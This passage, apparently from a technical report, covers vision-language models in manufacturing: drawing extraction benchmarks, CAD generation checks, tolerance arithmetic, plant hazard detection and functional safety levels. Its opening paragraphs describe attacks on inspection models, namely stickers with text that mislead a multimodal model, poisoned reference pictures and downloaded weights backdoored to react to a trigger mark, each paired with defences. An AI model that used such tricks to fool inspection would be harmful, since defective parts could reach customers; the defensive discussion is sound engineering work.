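For such attacks, the attacker must usually know the model's weights and be able to alter the picture between the camera and the software. The weights of CLIP and DINOv2 are public, which makes the first condition easier to meet for detectors built on them. But someone who can alter pictures inside the station could probably also change the threshold or the verdict directly. Restricting access to the station's network and logging every settings change protects against both kinds of tampering.

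Placing text in the camera's view takes much less access. A multimodal language model can read a sticker that says "inspected, no defects", and the chipped-bottle example showed how far a false sentence in the prompt can move a verdict. A sticker might have the same effect at an inspection station, but the bottle example didn't test this. A supplier's own "passed" stamp could also mislead the model by accident. An engineer can check for this problem by putting such labels on parts known to be defective. Keeping labels out of the cropped picture helps, as does running a conventional detector alongside the model, because the detector doesn't follow written instructions.

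Poisoned data means training or reference pictures that someone has chosen or altered to mislead the model. If a picture of a defective part is among the approved ones, a conventional detector learns to treat the defect as normal. Han and colleagues tested accidental contamination by replacing some of their eight good pictures with defective ones. Their correction still improved the average AUROC with three defective pictures among the eight, but the heat maps deteriorated earlier. The people who select or label the pictures are the most able to poison the data deliberately, so a second person should approve each picture.

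Downloaded weights carry a different risk, because someone could train a model to behave normally except when a particular mark appears. An acceptance test would not reveal this unless the mark was on a test part. The factory should download weights only from the original publisher, in a file format that cannot run code, and compare the file's checksum with the published one. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered the file after publication, but the model could have been unsound when it was published, so the factory still needs to audit passed parts.

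## Reading engineering drawings and design requirements

The limits that an inspection station enforces come from an engineering drawing or a written specification. According to *Ortho2CAD* (Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating CAD programs from drawings, manufacturers often exchange drawings as images, which are easy to share but hard to edit. A person or a model must then read the numbers from the image. A misread drawing can spoil every part the factory makes from it, whereas a wrong verdict at the inspection station affects one part.

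### What a drawing carries

A mechanical drawing shows a part in flat views from the front, top and sides, with solid lines for visible edges and dashed lines for hidden ones. Dimensions give the sizes, and tolerances give how much each size may vary. Notes and the title block, a table in the corner, give the material, heat treatment and revision number.

Many drawings also use geometric dimensioning and tolerancing (GD&T), a standard set of symbols for limits on shape and position. The symbols sit in a row of boxes called the feature control frame. For example, a frame might require a hole's axis to lie within a zone 0.1 mm across, measured from three reference surfaces (datums).

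One misread symbol can make a part useless. If a model reads "R10" (a radius of 10 mm) as "Ø10" (a diameter of 10 mm), the curve will be half the intended size. European drawings usually place the view from the left to the right of the front view, while American drawings usually place it to the left. A small symbol shows which convention applies, and someone who misreads it may put a feature on the wrong side of the part.

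Tolerances are just as easy to misread. Suppose a shaft of 19.95 ± 0.01 mm must turn in a hole of 20.00 ± 0.01 mm, which leaves a gap of at least 0.03 mm. If the model reads the shaft's tolerance as ± 0.1 mm, the workshop may accept a shaft 0.06 mm too thick for the smallest hole. A misread steel grade is more dangerous, because the part still fits but may break under load.

### Extracting dimensions and tolerances

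Engineers usually number each dimension and tolerance on a drawing by hand and copy it into an inspection sheet, a practice they call ballooning. Some drawings have hundreds of dimensions and tolerances.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Model for Automated Engineering Drawing Information Extraction* (2024) trained Florence-2, a small open vision-language model, to extract geometric tolerances, using a set of 400 drawings. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *From Drawings to Decisions* that the fine-tuned model did much better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training. But it read the whole sheet in one pass and lost accuracy on crowded drawings.

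Later systems find each annotation first and read it from a crop. Khan, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Hybrid Framework for Automated Interpretation of Multi-View Engineering Drawings*, use one detector to separate the views, notes and title block, and another to find the annotations within each view, including rotated ones. Donut, a small vision-language model, then turns each crop into structured text. The researchers fine-tuned Donut on dimensions and symbols but not on notes or title blocks. In the table, precision is the share of extracted values that are correct:

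| Content | Found by the detector | Precision of the reading | Recall of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 95% | 86.4% | 99.1% |
| Feature control frames | 97% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Surface-roughness symbols | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Notes | 98% | 68.1% | 100% |
| Title block | 99% | 52.2% | 54.5% |

The high recall means the model rarely left out a dimension. It could still have misread the values, because a misread number seems to lower only precision.

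The paper's overall precision of 93.2% for dimensions and symbols is also misleadingly high. It is an unweighted average of the first three rows, so roughness symbols count for a third of it, although they are only 152 of about 13,000 annotations. Weighting each row by its number of annotations gives about 88%, almost the same as the 88.5% in *From Drawings to Decisions*. The perfect score for roughness is probably based on about 15 symbols, and the detector missed nearly half of the roughness symbols in its own test.

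General-purpose models do about as well on simple questions about engineering drawings as a small model trained for the task. In *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,281 mechanical drawings, GPT-5 answered 85.0% of the questions on dimensions and annotations correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro 87.7%. A small model that the researchers trained on other drawings from the benchmark reached 90.7%. For many questions, the researchers used the majority answer from several strong models as the reference, and they dropped questions without a clear majority. This probably removed some of the annotations that are hardest for models to read.

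Questions that require combining information from several places are much harder. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 174 such questions about 45 complete mechanical drawings, and counted an answer only if every essential detail was correct. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 58.8%.

In their sample of errors, which also covers architectural and transport drawings, misread text and symbols caused only 12%. The largest group, 47%, came from relating things wrongly, such as matching a feature in one view to the wrong feature in another. A model can therefore copy every number correctly and still attach some of them to the wrong features.

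Sending four fixed, overlapping crops along with the full drawing raised the average score of four models from 36.4% to 49.3% across the three fields. But asking the models to locate the relevant area and then reread it lowered their average on mechanical drawings from 44.1% to 36.5%. This method also needs three requests, compared with one for fixed crops.

### From errors per dimension to errors per drawing

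A factory needs the whole drawing to be right. If a model reads each dimension correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all n dimensions correctly is

P(no errors) = aⁿ

A model that reads each dimension with 98% accuracy will read a 40-dimension drawing without error only 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ = 0.446), and a 200-dimension drawing less than 2% of the time. To read 95% of 40-dimension drawings without error, it would need 99.87% accuracy, or about one mistake in 780 dimensions. At the 86.4% precision that Khan, Yong and colleagues report for dimensions, it would read about one in 350 of the 40-dimension drawings without error.

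In practice, errors tend to cluster because a poor scan spoils many readings at once. At 98% accuracy, the model makes an average of 0.8 errors per 40-dimension drawing. If all the errors fell on one drawing in ten, 90% of the drawings would be perfect and the rest would have eight errors each. An engineer should therefore count error-free drawings as well as correct dimensions. By the rule used earlier for misses, 59 drawings in a row without an error would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of drawings contain one.

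### Matching a drawing to a part

Companies with old archives also want to find the CAD model for a drawing, or to confirm that the two match. *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this, using 1,000 computer-generated parts. Half of the parts had mostly flat and cylindrical faces, and the rest had mostly freeform surfaces.

In the verification task, six vision-language models each received a front-view drawing and a render (a shaded picture of a CAD model) and had to say whether they showed the same part. The render could show the part from any of six directions. The drawing and render matched in half of the 1,000 pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers ran the task once with plain drawings and once with two dimensions added to each view.

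In the retrieval task, the model had to pick the right part from four renders, all from the same direction as the drawing. Guessing would score 25%. All figures are percentages, and the two middle columns are for drawings without dimensions:

| Model | Verification, no dimensions | Verification, with dimensions | Matching pairs accepted | Wrong pairs rejected | Four-way retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
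| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 72.8 | 54.1 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.4 | 67.0 | 35.6 | 95.2 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.0 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.4 | 52.4 | 8.6 | 98.2 | 27.4 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 62.4 | 63.7 | 40.0 | 84.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 68.5 | 69.9 | 44.0 | 93.0 | 24.1 |

The models had similar verification scores but behaved very differently. Mistral rejected nearly every wrong pair because it answered "no" to almost everything. Claude tended to answer "yes", especially when the drawing included dimensions, in which case it rejected only 33% of the wrong pairs. Adding dimensions lowered Claude's score by 4.5 points, which was the only statistically significant effect of adding them.

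None of the models would be much use for auditing an archive of drawings. If 20 of 1,000 drawings were filed with the wrong CAD model, GPT-5.6 Luna would flag about 13 of them at the rates in the table, along with 291 drawings that were filed correctly.

The direction of view explains many of the errors. When no dimensions were given, Claude accepted 98% of matching pairs if the render showed the part from the right, but 46% if it showed the top. Qwen3-VL's acceptance rate fell from 91% on left-side renders to 21% on top ones. A side view keeps the part's height and upright position, while a view from above can have a completely different outline.

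No model improved significantly when asked to reason step by step about how the part would look from the other direction, and Qwen3-VL lost 4.9 points. The request mostly changed which answer the models tended to give. Mistral went from accepting 9% of matching pairs to 76%, but its accuracy rose by only about one point.

Valverde and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 20,000 pairs, but this improved its verification score only slightly. The score rose by 1.5 points without dimensions, which could be chance, and by 3.9 points with them. The fine-tuned model rejected more wrong pairs but accepted fewer matching ones, and it still failed on renders from above and below.

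The fine-tuned model's retrieval score dropped to chance, but this may be partly because it mislabelled the options. In 54% of cases, it gave the letter after the correct one, and it sometimes answered "E" when the options ended at "D", apparently because it counted the drawing as the first option. It may therefore have recognised the right part more often than before training, but an automatic system would still have received the wrong letter.

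Image encoders without a language model look more promising for searching a parts library. The researchers gave DINOv3, a vision-only encoder, six drawn views of a part and had it rank 10,000 parts by similarity. It ranked the correct part first 43% of the time, or 65% when the software was given the direction of each view. A simple comparison of outlines did so 20% and 49% of the time, respectively. Gemini, the best language model, chose from only four parts but was given only one view, so the results are not directly comparable.

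Real drawings would probably be harder, because the test drawings were clean, with no tolerances, section views or title blocks. The wrong pairs also showed different parts, rather than two revisions of the same part with one hole moved.

### Applying rules and judging a design

To check a design against a rule book, a model has to find the relevant rule, read the matching value from the drawing and compare the two. Ordinary software can do the comparison. If the model does each of the first two steps correctly 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time.

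DesignQA, by Doris, Grandi and colleagues, was an early test of this work, with 1,451 questions that combine the rules of a student racing-car competition with CAD images and drawings. The 2024 models it tested, including GPT-4o, had trouble finding the right rules, recognising components and analysing the drawings. Those models are now out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

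*MechVQA* reports newer results on faults in the drawing itself. Experts removed necessary dimensions from some drawings, added redundant ones or inserted wrong sizes. On questions about these anomalies, GPT-5 scored 71.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 78.4% and the specially trained model 86.9%. These accuracy figures do not separate missed faults from false alarms.

In *From Concept to Manufacturing*, Picard and colleagues put more than 1,000 questions to early models such as GPT-4V, on tasks ranging from comparing sketches to judging whether a part could be manufactured. In *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans*, von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge (2026) cite that work as evidence of the limits of these models' spatial reasoning. Their system leaves most spatial questions to a physics simulator.

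The simulator takes a product apart piece by piece. It removes a part only if the part can come out without a collision, the tool has room and the remaining parts stay stable. Reversing the order of removal gives an assembly plan. Language models choose the tools and write the instructions. They chose the right tool for 88.6% of 158 parts. If the simulator finds no workable order, the system reports which parts are responsible. But the simulator tolerates small overlaps, such as those caused by a slightly oversized screw, so it cannot replace a check of the tolerances.

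Software can also use the CAD geometry to answer some manufacturing questions, such as which directions a cutter can reach a surface from. A language model is better suited to explaining the answer to the designer than to calculating it.

### Which checks catch a misreading

*Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) divides the work on building plans in a similar way. Conventional software measures the coordinates, because a 0.3 m shift in the building is only 3 mm on a 1:100 plan, which a model can hardly judge from a shrunken image. The vision-language model interprets symbols and may propose only certain kinds of change, which the software then checks. A wrong interpretation can still pass this check, so the paper treats the output as a draft for someone to review.

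For machine parts, the simplest check is arithmetic. If a stepped shaft has sections of 20, 35 and 25 mm and an overall length of 80 mm, a model that reads 35 as 36 gets a total of 81, and the software can flag the conflict. However, good drafting practice avoids redundant dimensions, so many drawings leave out one section or the total, which makes this check impossible. The check also misses errors that cancel each other.

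Comparing two readings of a drawing can catch errors in any kind of entry. Suppose a drawing has 40 dimensions and each reading gets 2% of them wrong, independently. The readings disagree on about 1.6 dimensions, which a person can settle, and both are wrong on only 0.04% of dimensions. But if half of the first reading's errors recur identically in the second, 1% of dimensions are wrong without any disagreement, and only 67% of drawings are free of errors (0.99⁴⁰) even after a person settles the disagreements. Sending the same image to the same model twice is therefore a weak check. It is better to have a different model do the second reading from different crops, and better still to have a person do it.

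If a CAD file exists, software can measure each feature and compare it with the reading. It has to compare feature by feature, because a misread 12 may happen to match some other hole. The table shows what each check does with typical errors:

| Error | Dimension chain | Second reading | CAD file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 35 read as 36 | Caught if the drawing also gives the total | Caught unless both readings make the same mistake | Caught |
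| Tolerance of ± 0.05 read as ± 0.5 | Missed | Caught unless both readings make the same mistake | Missed unless the file includes tolerances |
| Correct number, wrong feature | Caught only if it upsets a total | Often missed if both models confuse the views | Caught if the feature's size differs |
| Wrong steel grade | Missed | Caught unless both readings make the same mistake | Missed unless the file lists the material |
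| Outdated drawing | Missed | Missed | Caught if the file is current and the change affects a size |

If a reliable CAD file exists, the factory should take the sizes from it and use the vision-language model only for what the file lacks, usually tolerances, materials and notes. Arithmetic and geometric checks cannot verify these entries, so a person should compare each one with a crop of the original drawing before anyone cuts metal, starting with those that affect fit or strength.

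## Generating CAD models and checking them before manufacture

A vision-language model can write a CAD program for a part from a sentence, a photograph or a drawing. A program is more useful than a bare three-dimensional shape because an engineer can change a dimension and run it again. However, a part with a wrong dimension often looks much like the correct one on screen, so mistakes are easy to overlook.

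### A plate with two holes

Suppose an engineer asks for a plate of 80 by 40 mm, 5 mm thick, with two clearance holes for M5 screws, 60 mm apart. A correct program in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, is short:

```python
import cadquery as cq

length, width, thickness = 80, 40, 5   # mm
hole_diameter = 5.5
hole_spacing = 60

plate = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
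    .pushPoints([(-hole_spacing / 2, 0), (hole_spacing / 2, 0)])
    .hole(hole_diameter)
)
```

The `hole` command takes a diameter, but a similar command, `circle`, takes a radius. A model could easily replace the last command with these two:

```python
    .circle(hole_diameter)
    .cutThruAll()
```

The program still runs and produces a valid solid, but the holes are now 11 mm wide. The head of an ordinary M5 cap screw is 8.5 mm across, so the screw would fall through the hole.

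Most benchmarks would hardly penalise this error. The correct plate has a volume of 15,762 mm³. The faulty plate has a volume of 15,050 mm³ and lies entirely inside the correct one, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.95. A plate with no holes would score even higher, at 0.985.

### How a model revises its program

Joglekar and colleagues built a typical revision loop for turning drawings into CadQuery programs:

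1. The model writes a program from the drawing and a short instruction.
2. Software runs the program. If it fails or produces no solid, the model writes a patch, up to five times.
3. Software draws the front, top and right views of the solid.
4. The model compares these views with the original drawing, plans changes and rewrites the program.
5. After two rounds of comparison, the model looks at the views of every version and picks the closest match, since the last version is not always the best.

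Step 2 would not catch the 11 mm holes, because the program still runs. Step 4 might, since the holes look twice as large as they should. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 initially made holes too large, then shrank them after the comparison. A hole of 5.0 mm instead of 5.5 mm would be much harder to notice in a picture.

Revision can also introduce errors. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) describes another loop, in which the revision instructions tell the model to add a rounded edge if the design has none, even if nobody asked for one. With numerical feedback, the four leading models did best after a single revision on 62% to 83% of problems, and their average scores fell in later rounds, so every version is worth keeping.

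### What the benchmark scores measure

*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tested eleven models on 18,000 parts and objects from public collections, and the models produced more than 1.4 million programs. Some models received a picture of the part, while others received a mesh, a surface of small triangles that describes the whole shape.

The table gives results for clean meshes and for single grey pictures. A program is valid if it runs and produces a solid. Surface IoU is the share of points on each surface that lie close to the other surface (within 1% of the diagonal of the part's bounding box), averaged over the two surfaces.

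| Model | Input | Valid programs | IoU | Surface IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADFit | Mesh | 98.1% | 0.859 | 0.679 |
| CAD-Coder | Picture | 95.0% | 0.354 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Picture | 79.8% | 0.412 | 0.108 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Picture | 72.9% | 0.382 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4 | Picture | 51.3% | 0.158 | 0.029 |

CADFit and CAD-Coder are specialised CAD systems developed by some of the same researchers. CADFit's task is easier in one respect, because a mesh shows the back of the part and a single picture does not. The general-purpose models had one attempt each, with no tools or chance to correct themselves, so their scores probably understate what they could do in a revision loop.

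Each figure in the two IoU columns is the average of 14 medians, one for each group of parts. A program that fails counts as zero, so a group's median is zero if more than half of its programs fail. GPT-5.4 scored 0.618 on the simplest group but zero on mechanical components, so its low average partly reflects programs that did not run.

Scores fell as parts became more complex. In one collection, Claude's score fell from 0.64 on parts with 3 to 9 faces to 0.44 on parts with at least 19. Imperfect input can lower scores more. When the researchers roughened the meshes slightly, CADFit's score fell by only 0.05, but that of another specialised system, CADEvolve, fell from 0.71 to 0.13. Anyone who wants to turn a scan of a worn part into a CAD program should test the system on real scans.

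Joglekar and colleagues compared three methods for drawings. The first is fine-tuning, which trains a small model on drawings paired with correct programs. The second is reinforcement learning, which needs only the correct solid. The model writes eight programs for each drawing, and training makes those with an above-average IoU more likely. The third is the revision loop, which needs no training. The table shows the average IoU on 100 drawings from each of four test sets:

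| Method | DeepCAD | ZeroToCAD1m | Fusion 360 | Fusion 360, dimensions added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on DeepCAD | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| The same model, then reinforcement learning on Fusion 360 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 with the revision loop | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

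Fine-tuning worked well only on drawings like those in the training set. The model trained with reinforcement learning produced valid solids for every drawing in all four sets, but the solids' average IoU was only 0.30 on the hand-dimensioned drawings. A model can therefore produce valid programs every time and still get the parts mostly wrong.

The revision loop improved GPT-5.5's scores on every set. Some of the gain came from repairing programs that had not run. On ZeroToCAD1m, 12 of the first 100 programs failed to run and scored zero. Raising those 12 to the average score of the other 88 would have increased the overall score from 0.59 to 0.67, and that increase is more than half of the total gain.

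Drawings with hand-placed dimensions are closer to what a workshop receives and contain more information, but all the models did worse on them. The researchers suggest that the models sometimes mistook dimension lines for edges of the part. The scoring software can also fail. One solid that looked accurate scored zero because the software could not compute the overlap.

The figure was much higher in the 97-problem study by de Curtò and colleagues, where the four leading models, all with openly available weights, produced a mesh in 98.97% of cases (96 of 97). But these models filled in a form with the dimensions and holes of a plate, box, cylinder or L-bracket instead of writing CAD programs, and fixed software built the mesh. A mesh counted as a success if it was not empty and the software raised no error, so the 11 mm holes would pass. A separate score for correct holes, main dimensions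 and edge treatments averaged about 0.88 for these models when the test included a vision-language critic.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisCAD*, present a model from the Chinese industrial supplier JD Industrial. VisCAD-M1 scored 0.554 on average over two collections of tests, compared with 0.550 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model they tried. The score is an average of four others:

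score = (share of programs that run + IoU + surface IoU + judge's score / 100) / 4

The judge is another vision-language model, Kimi K2.6. VisCAD-M1 leads by only 0.0044, a gap that a gain of 1.8 percentage points on any one of the four components would produce. The company built one of the two collections itself and has not published it.

This formula treats failed programs differently than CADBench does. Failures lower the first component but do not count as zeros in the others. On written requests, only about 33 of Kimi K3's 568 programs ran, yet it had the highest IoU of any model. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many programs ran and whether failures count as zeros.

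VisCAD-M1, unlike GPT-5.5, did not improve when it revised its own programs. Joglekar and colleagues argue that specialised training weakens a small model's ability to use feedback, which could explain the difference. VisCAD-M1's score did rise, to 0.580, when it wrote 16 programs for each request and picked the best from pictures of the results. This increased its lead over the general-purpose models, but the comparison is not fair because they had only one attempt.

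CADBench, VisCAD and Ortho2CAD all rescale the generated part to match the correct one before measuring overlap. An otherwise correct plate modelled in inches instead of millimetres would be about 25 times too large and still score 1.0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results on drawings do not measure accuracy in millimetres. A high score therefore does not show that a part will fit another.

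A close match in volume between a generated CAD model and a reference model does not show that the part is strong or that a factory can make it. Rounding a sharp inside corner hardly changes the volume, but it can determine whether the part cracks or whether a milling cutter can produce the corner. Strength also depends on the material and the load, which the solid model does not specify.

All four studies score geometry on a computer, and none reports how generated parts performed after manufacture, so they don't show how often AI-assisted designs fail in real products. Estimating that would also require knowing how many such designs went into production and what checks they had passed.

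### When a model judges the design

A vision-language model can compare a picture of a design with the request and list what is missing. This helps catch obvious mistakes, but several results suggest that the model's approval is weak evidence that the design is correct.

The VisCAD judge's instructions exclude overall scale, so it can give full marks to a part of the wrong size. Its scores can also rank models differently from geometric overlap (IoU). On one set of 300 pictures, VisCAD-M1 had a higher IoU than Gemini (0.55 against 0.53), but the judge gave it a lower score (82 points against 87). For products with several parts, the same judge gave VisCAD's assembly system 85 points, against 68 for Codex and 52 for Claude Code, two general coding agents. Nearly all the attempts exported an assembly, so VisCAD's lead depends on the judge's scores.

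In the 97-problem study, the vision-language critic gave INTELLECT the second-highest average score of the seven models, although only 28 of its 97 designs produced a mesh. A design without a mesh can't be rendered, so the average may mostly reflect the 28 designs that had one.

In the assembly-planning study by von Arx and colleagues, a vision-language model's assessment of assembly manuals depended heavily on its instructions. GPT-5.4 wrote the text of the manuals, and the vision-language model then checked whether each page contained the information an assembler needs. It found 77 of 127 items (60.6%). After the researchers gave it a short explanation of the page layout, it found 104 (81.9%) on the same pages. The model never had to carry out a step, so neither figure shows how many steps a person would get right.

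Asking the same model again may not reveal its errors, as with readings of a drawing. In a separate test, the model had to choose the axis and direction in which each of ten screwing tools works. It answered consistently across repeated runs but was right for only five tools.

An engineer can test a judge the same way as an inspection model, using both good designs and designs with known errors. The errors should include holes of the wrong size, missing features and parts at the wrong scale.

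### The checks in order

The cheapest checks come first, and software can do most of them without a language model:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The program runs | Syntax errors and impossible operations | Wrong numbers |
| 2. The solid is valid | Gaps, surfaces that cross and loose pieces | A closed solid of the wrong shape |
| 3. Dimensions match the requirement | The 11 mm holes | Requirements that someone misread or left out |
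| 4. Parts do not interfere | Overlaps in the assembled position | Collisions during movement or assembly |
| 5. Tolerances add up | Parts that fit only at their nominal sizes | Bending, wear and expansion from heat |
| 6. The design follows manufacturing rules | Walls that are too thin, corners that no cutter can reach | Limits of a machine or material that the rules don't cover |
| 7. Simulation | Excessive stress or bending | Wrong loads, supports or material data |
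| 8. Physical prototype | Problems that the earlier checks' assumptions hid | Variation between parts, and slow failures such as fatigue |
| 9. Sign-off by a responsible engineer | A wrong requirement or a missing check | Anything the engineer does not examine |

The second check should confirm that a program meant to make one part produces exactly one solid, as well as a closed surface. A closed surface alone proves little because separate solids can each be watertight. In the 97-problem study, the researchers report that all 512 exported meshes were watertight, even though the software makes an L-bracket by putting two boxes in one file without fusing them.

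For the third check, software measures the finished solid instead of reading the numbers in the program. The example plate should measure 80 by 40 by 5 mm and have two cylindrical holes, each 5.5 mm in diameter, with their axes 60 mm apart. In the faulty program, `hole_diameter` is still 5.5, so only the measurement reveals the error. A person should write or confirm the list of requirements, because if the model misread the drawing and also wrote the list, the wrong part would match it.

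A product whose parts don't overlap in the assembled position may still be impossible to put together. The disassembly simulator that von Arx and colleagues use can test for this. It flagged 47 of 200 existing designs as having no stable starting position, even with two parts held in place. The files contained almost no screws, so many of these warnings may reflect incomplete files rather than bad designs.

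The next check adds up the tolerances. Suppose the plate screws onto a housing with two threaded holes, also 60 mm apart. Each 5 mm screw has 0.5 mm of play in its 5.5 mm hole, so the two hole spacings may differ by up to 0.5 mm. If each spacing has a tolerance of ± 0.3 mm, then

worst case = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 mm

The CAD models line up perfectly, but parts made at opposite limits of their tolerances will not fit together. Such pairs are rare, so most will fit. If the errors are independent and the dimensions are centred on 60 mm, engineers often combine the tolerances as √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 mm. The factory can accept a few misfits, tighten the tolerance to ±0.25 mm or make the holes larger. A language model can propose the chain of dimensions, but an engineer has to confirm that the chain includes every part that affects the fit.

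Manufacturing rules depend on the process, so a design that passes the rules for 3D printing may be impossible to mill. A milling cutter leaves rounded inside corners, a moulded part needs slightly sloping walls to come out of the mould, and a 3D printer may need supports under overhangs. Software can check a design against these rules once someone has chosen the process and machine.

A simulation can solve its equations accurately and still give the wrong stress if the supports or loads are entered incorrectly. Suppose a flat arm of length L is fixed at one end and carries a force F at its middle. The largest bending moment, which determines the stress, is F × L / 2. If a vision-language model mistakenly fixes both ends in the simulation, the moment becomes F × L / 8. The calculated stress is then a quarter of the true value, and the calculated sag at the load is an eighth of the true value.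 The simulation would finish without an error message, and refining its mesh would not correct the result. Similarly, entering a load of 50 N instead of 500 N would make the calculated stress ten times too low.

The risk is greater when the same model designs the part and sets up the simulation, because one misunderstanding can affect both. An engineer should take the loads, supports and material from the requirements, not from the model's summary, and compare the simulation result with a rough hand calculation. Adding up the forces at the supports shows whether the total load is right, but not whether the supports are in the right place.

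A simulation can also leave out something that matters to people. In the assembly-planning study, the researchers tuned their planner to minimise a simulated assembly time, which was based on a robot arm and added no time for holding a part in place. The tuned plans cut simulated time by 35% compared with an earlier method, but they required assemblers to hold more than twice as many parts per step as plans made with priorities the researchers had set by hand. The plans with hand-set priorities still cut simulated time by 24%.

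Prototyping tests a physical part, but only under the conditions that someone thinks to try. Engineers can use a printed plastic plate to check whether the screws line up, but they learn little from it about the strength of an aluminium one. Strength tests need the production material and process, and usually several parts.

The engineer who signs off the design needs the requirements, the program, the measured dimensions, the simulation inputs and the test results, because a rendered picture does not show most of the errors described here. If the part's failure could injure someone, these records also become evidence in the assurance case.

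Any later change to the program requires repeating the checks. If someone shortens the example plate by changing `length` from 80 to 60, the holes stay 60 mm apart and their centres lie on the ends of the plate. The program still runs and produces a valid solid, but with a half-round notch at each end. CADBench would not reveal this weakness because it scores the finished shape and does not test edits to the program.

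## When a wrong verdict could injure someone

A vision-language model's mistake can injure someone in three ways. A model at an inspection station may pass a cracked brake part, which later breaks in a customer's car. A model that should stop a robot when a person comes near may fail to detect the person. A model monitoring a plant for hazards may miss a fire or a worker without a helmet.

Some mistakes leave more time than others to prevent an injury. Later tests may still catch a cracked brake part that the model missed, and someone in the plant may smell smoke, but a robot arm can hit a person in less than a second. A model that detects people near a machine therefore has to meet the strictest requirements.

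### Looking for hazards in a plant

The most direct test of plant assessment is in *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company TetraBOT Intelligence. They collected data from 41 inspection robots that patrol tunnels, power facilities, metal works, coal conveyors, and oil, gas and chemical plants. The 2,239 points where the robots stopped yielded 5,013 labelled cases.

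The robots also recorded heat, sound and gas levels, but the models in the test received only one colour picture and a standard prompt. They had to describe the scene and choose a safety level. Level I is the most serious, and the right answer depends on the site:

| Hazard | Oil, gas and chemicals | Coal conveyor | Tunnel | Power | Metal works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open flame or smoke | I | I | I | I | I |
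| No hard hat | I | I | II | II | I |
| Smoking | I | I | III | I | II |
| No gloves | I | II | III | II | II |
| Pooled water | II | III | III | II | III |

A model has to recognise the site as well as the hazard. GLM-4.6 sometimes misclassified a coal-handling area as an oil or chemical plant. It would then rate missing gloves at level I instead of level II, even if it had identified the worker's bare hands correctly.

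Some small models beat larger ones, and reasoning made more difference than size. The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering was about eight percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version and raised fewer false alarms. In AD-Copilot's comparison, however, general models did worse at spotting defective parts when they reasoned. This may be because rating a hazard requires combining what is in the picture with a rule about the site, while spotting a scratch depends mostly on seeing it.

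GPT-5.2 misclassified more than 30% of the normal scenes, often because of glare, shadows or dust. The test set had 999 normal pictures and 251 abnormal ones, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 76% even if it had classified every abnormal picture correctly. Calling every picture normal would have scored 80%. If the robots took one picture at each point twice a day, and four fifths of the scenes were normal, this error rate on normal scenes would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a day.

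Accuracy also gives a missed fire the same weight as a false alarm about a puddle. Liu and colleagues report that models missed clear violations such as phone use and missing helmets or gloves, often because the object was small or partly hidden. The test also provides little evidence about metal works, where only 0.1% of the cases were abnormal.

In homes, models mostly err by overlooking hazards. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) had models explore homes and report dangers. The best commercial model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, found 29.9% of the hazards and had an F1-score of 34.7, compared with 98.0 for a human inspector. The models mainly reported things a person could trip over and did especially badly on objects that might fall. Homes differ from factories, but neither study supports replacing a smoke detector, a gas alarm or a safety officer's round with a model. A model could supplement them if someone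 has time to check its warnings.

### What functional safety requires

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A safety function is meant to bring a machine to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specific hazardous event occurs, such as someone opening the guard of a running press. These definitions come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and are repeated in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. Machine builders also use ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls.

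Under IEC 61508, engineers should first design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. Safety functions belong to the second step, so before asking how well a model detects people, an engineer should ask whether the robot could move slowly and gently enough not to hurt anyone.

The greater the remaining risk, the more reliable the safety function has to be. IEC 61508 expresses this as a safety integrity level (SIL) and ISO 13849 as a performance level (PL). For functions that act often or continuously, the two scales line up as follows:

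| SIL | PL | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | b and c | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | None | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

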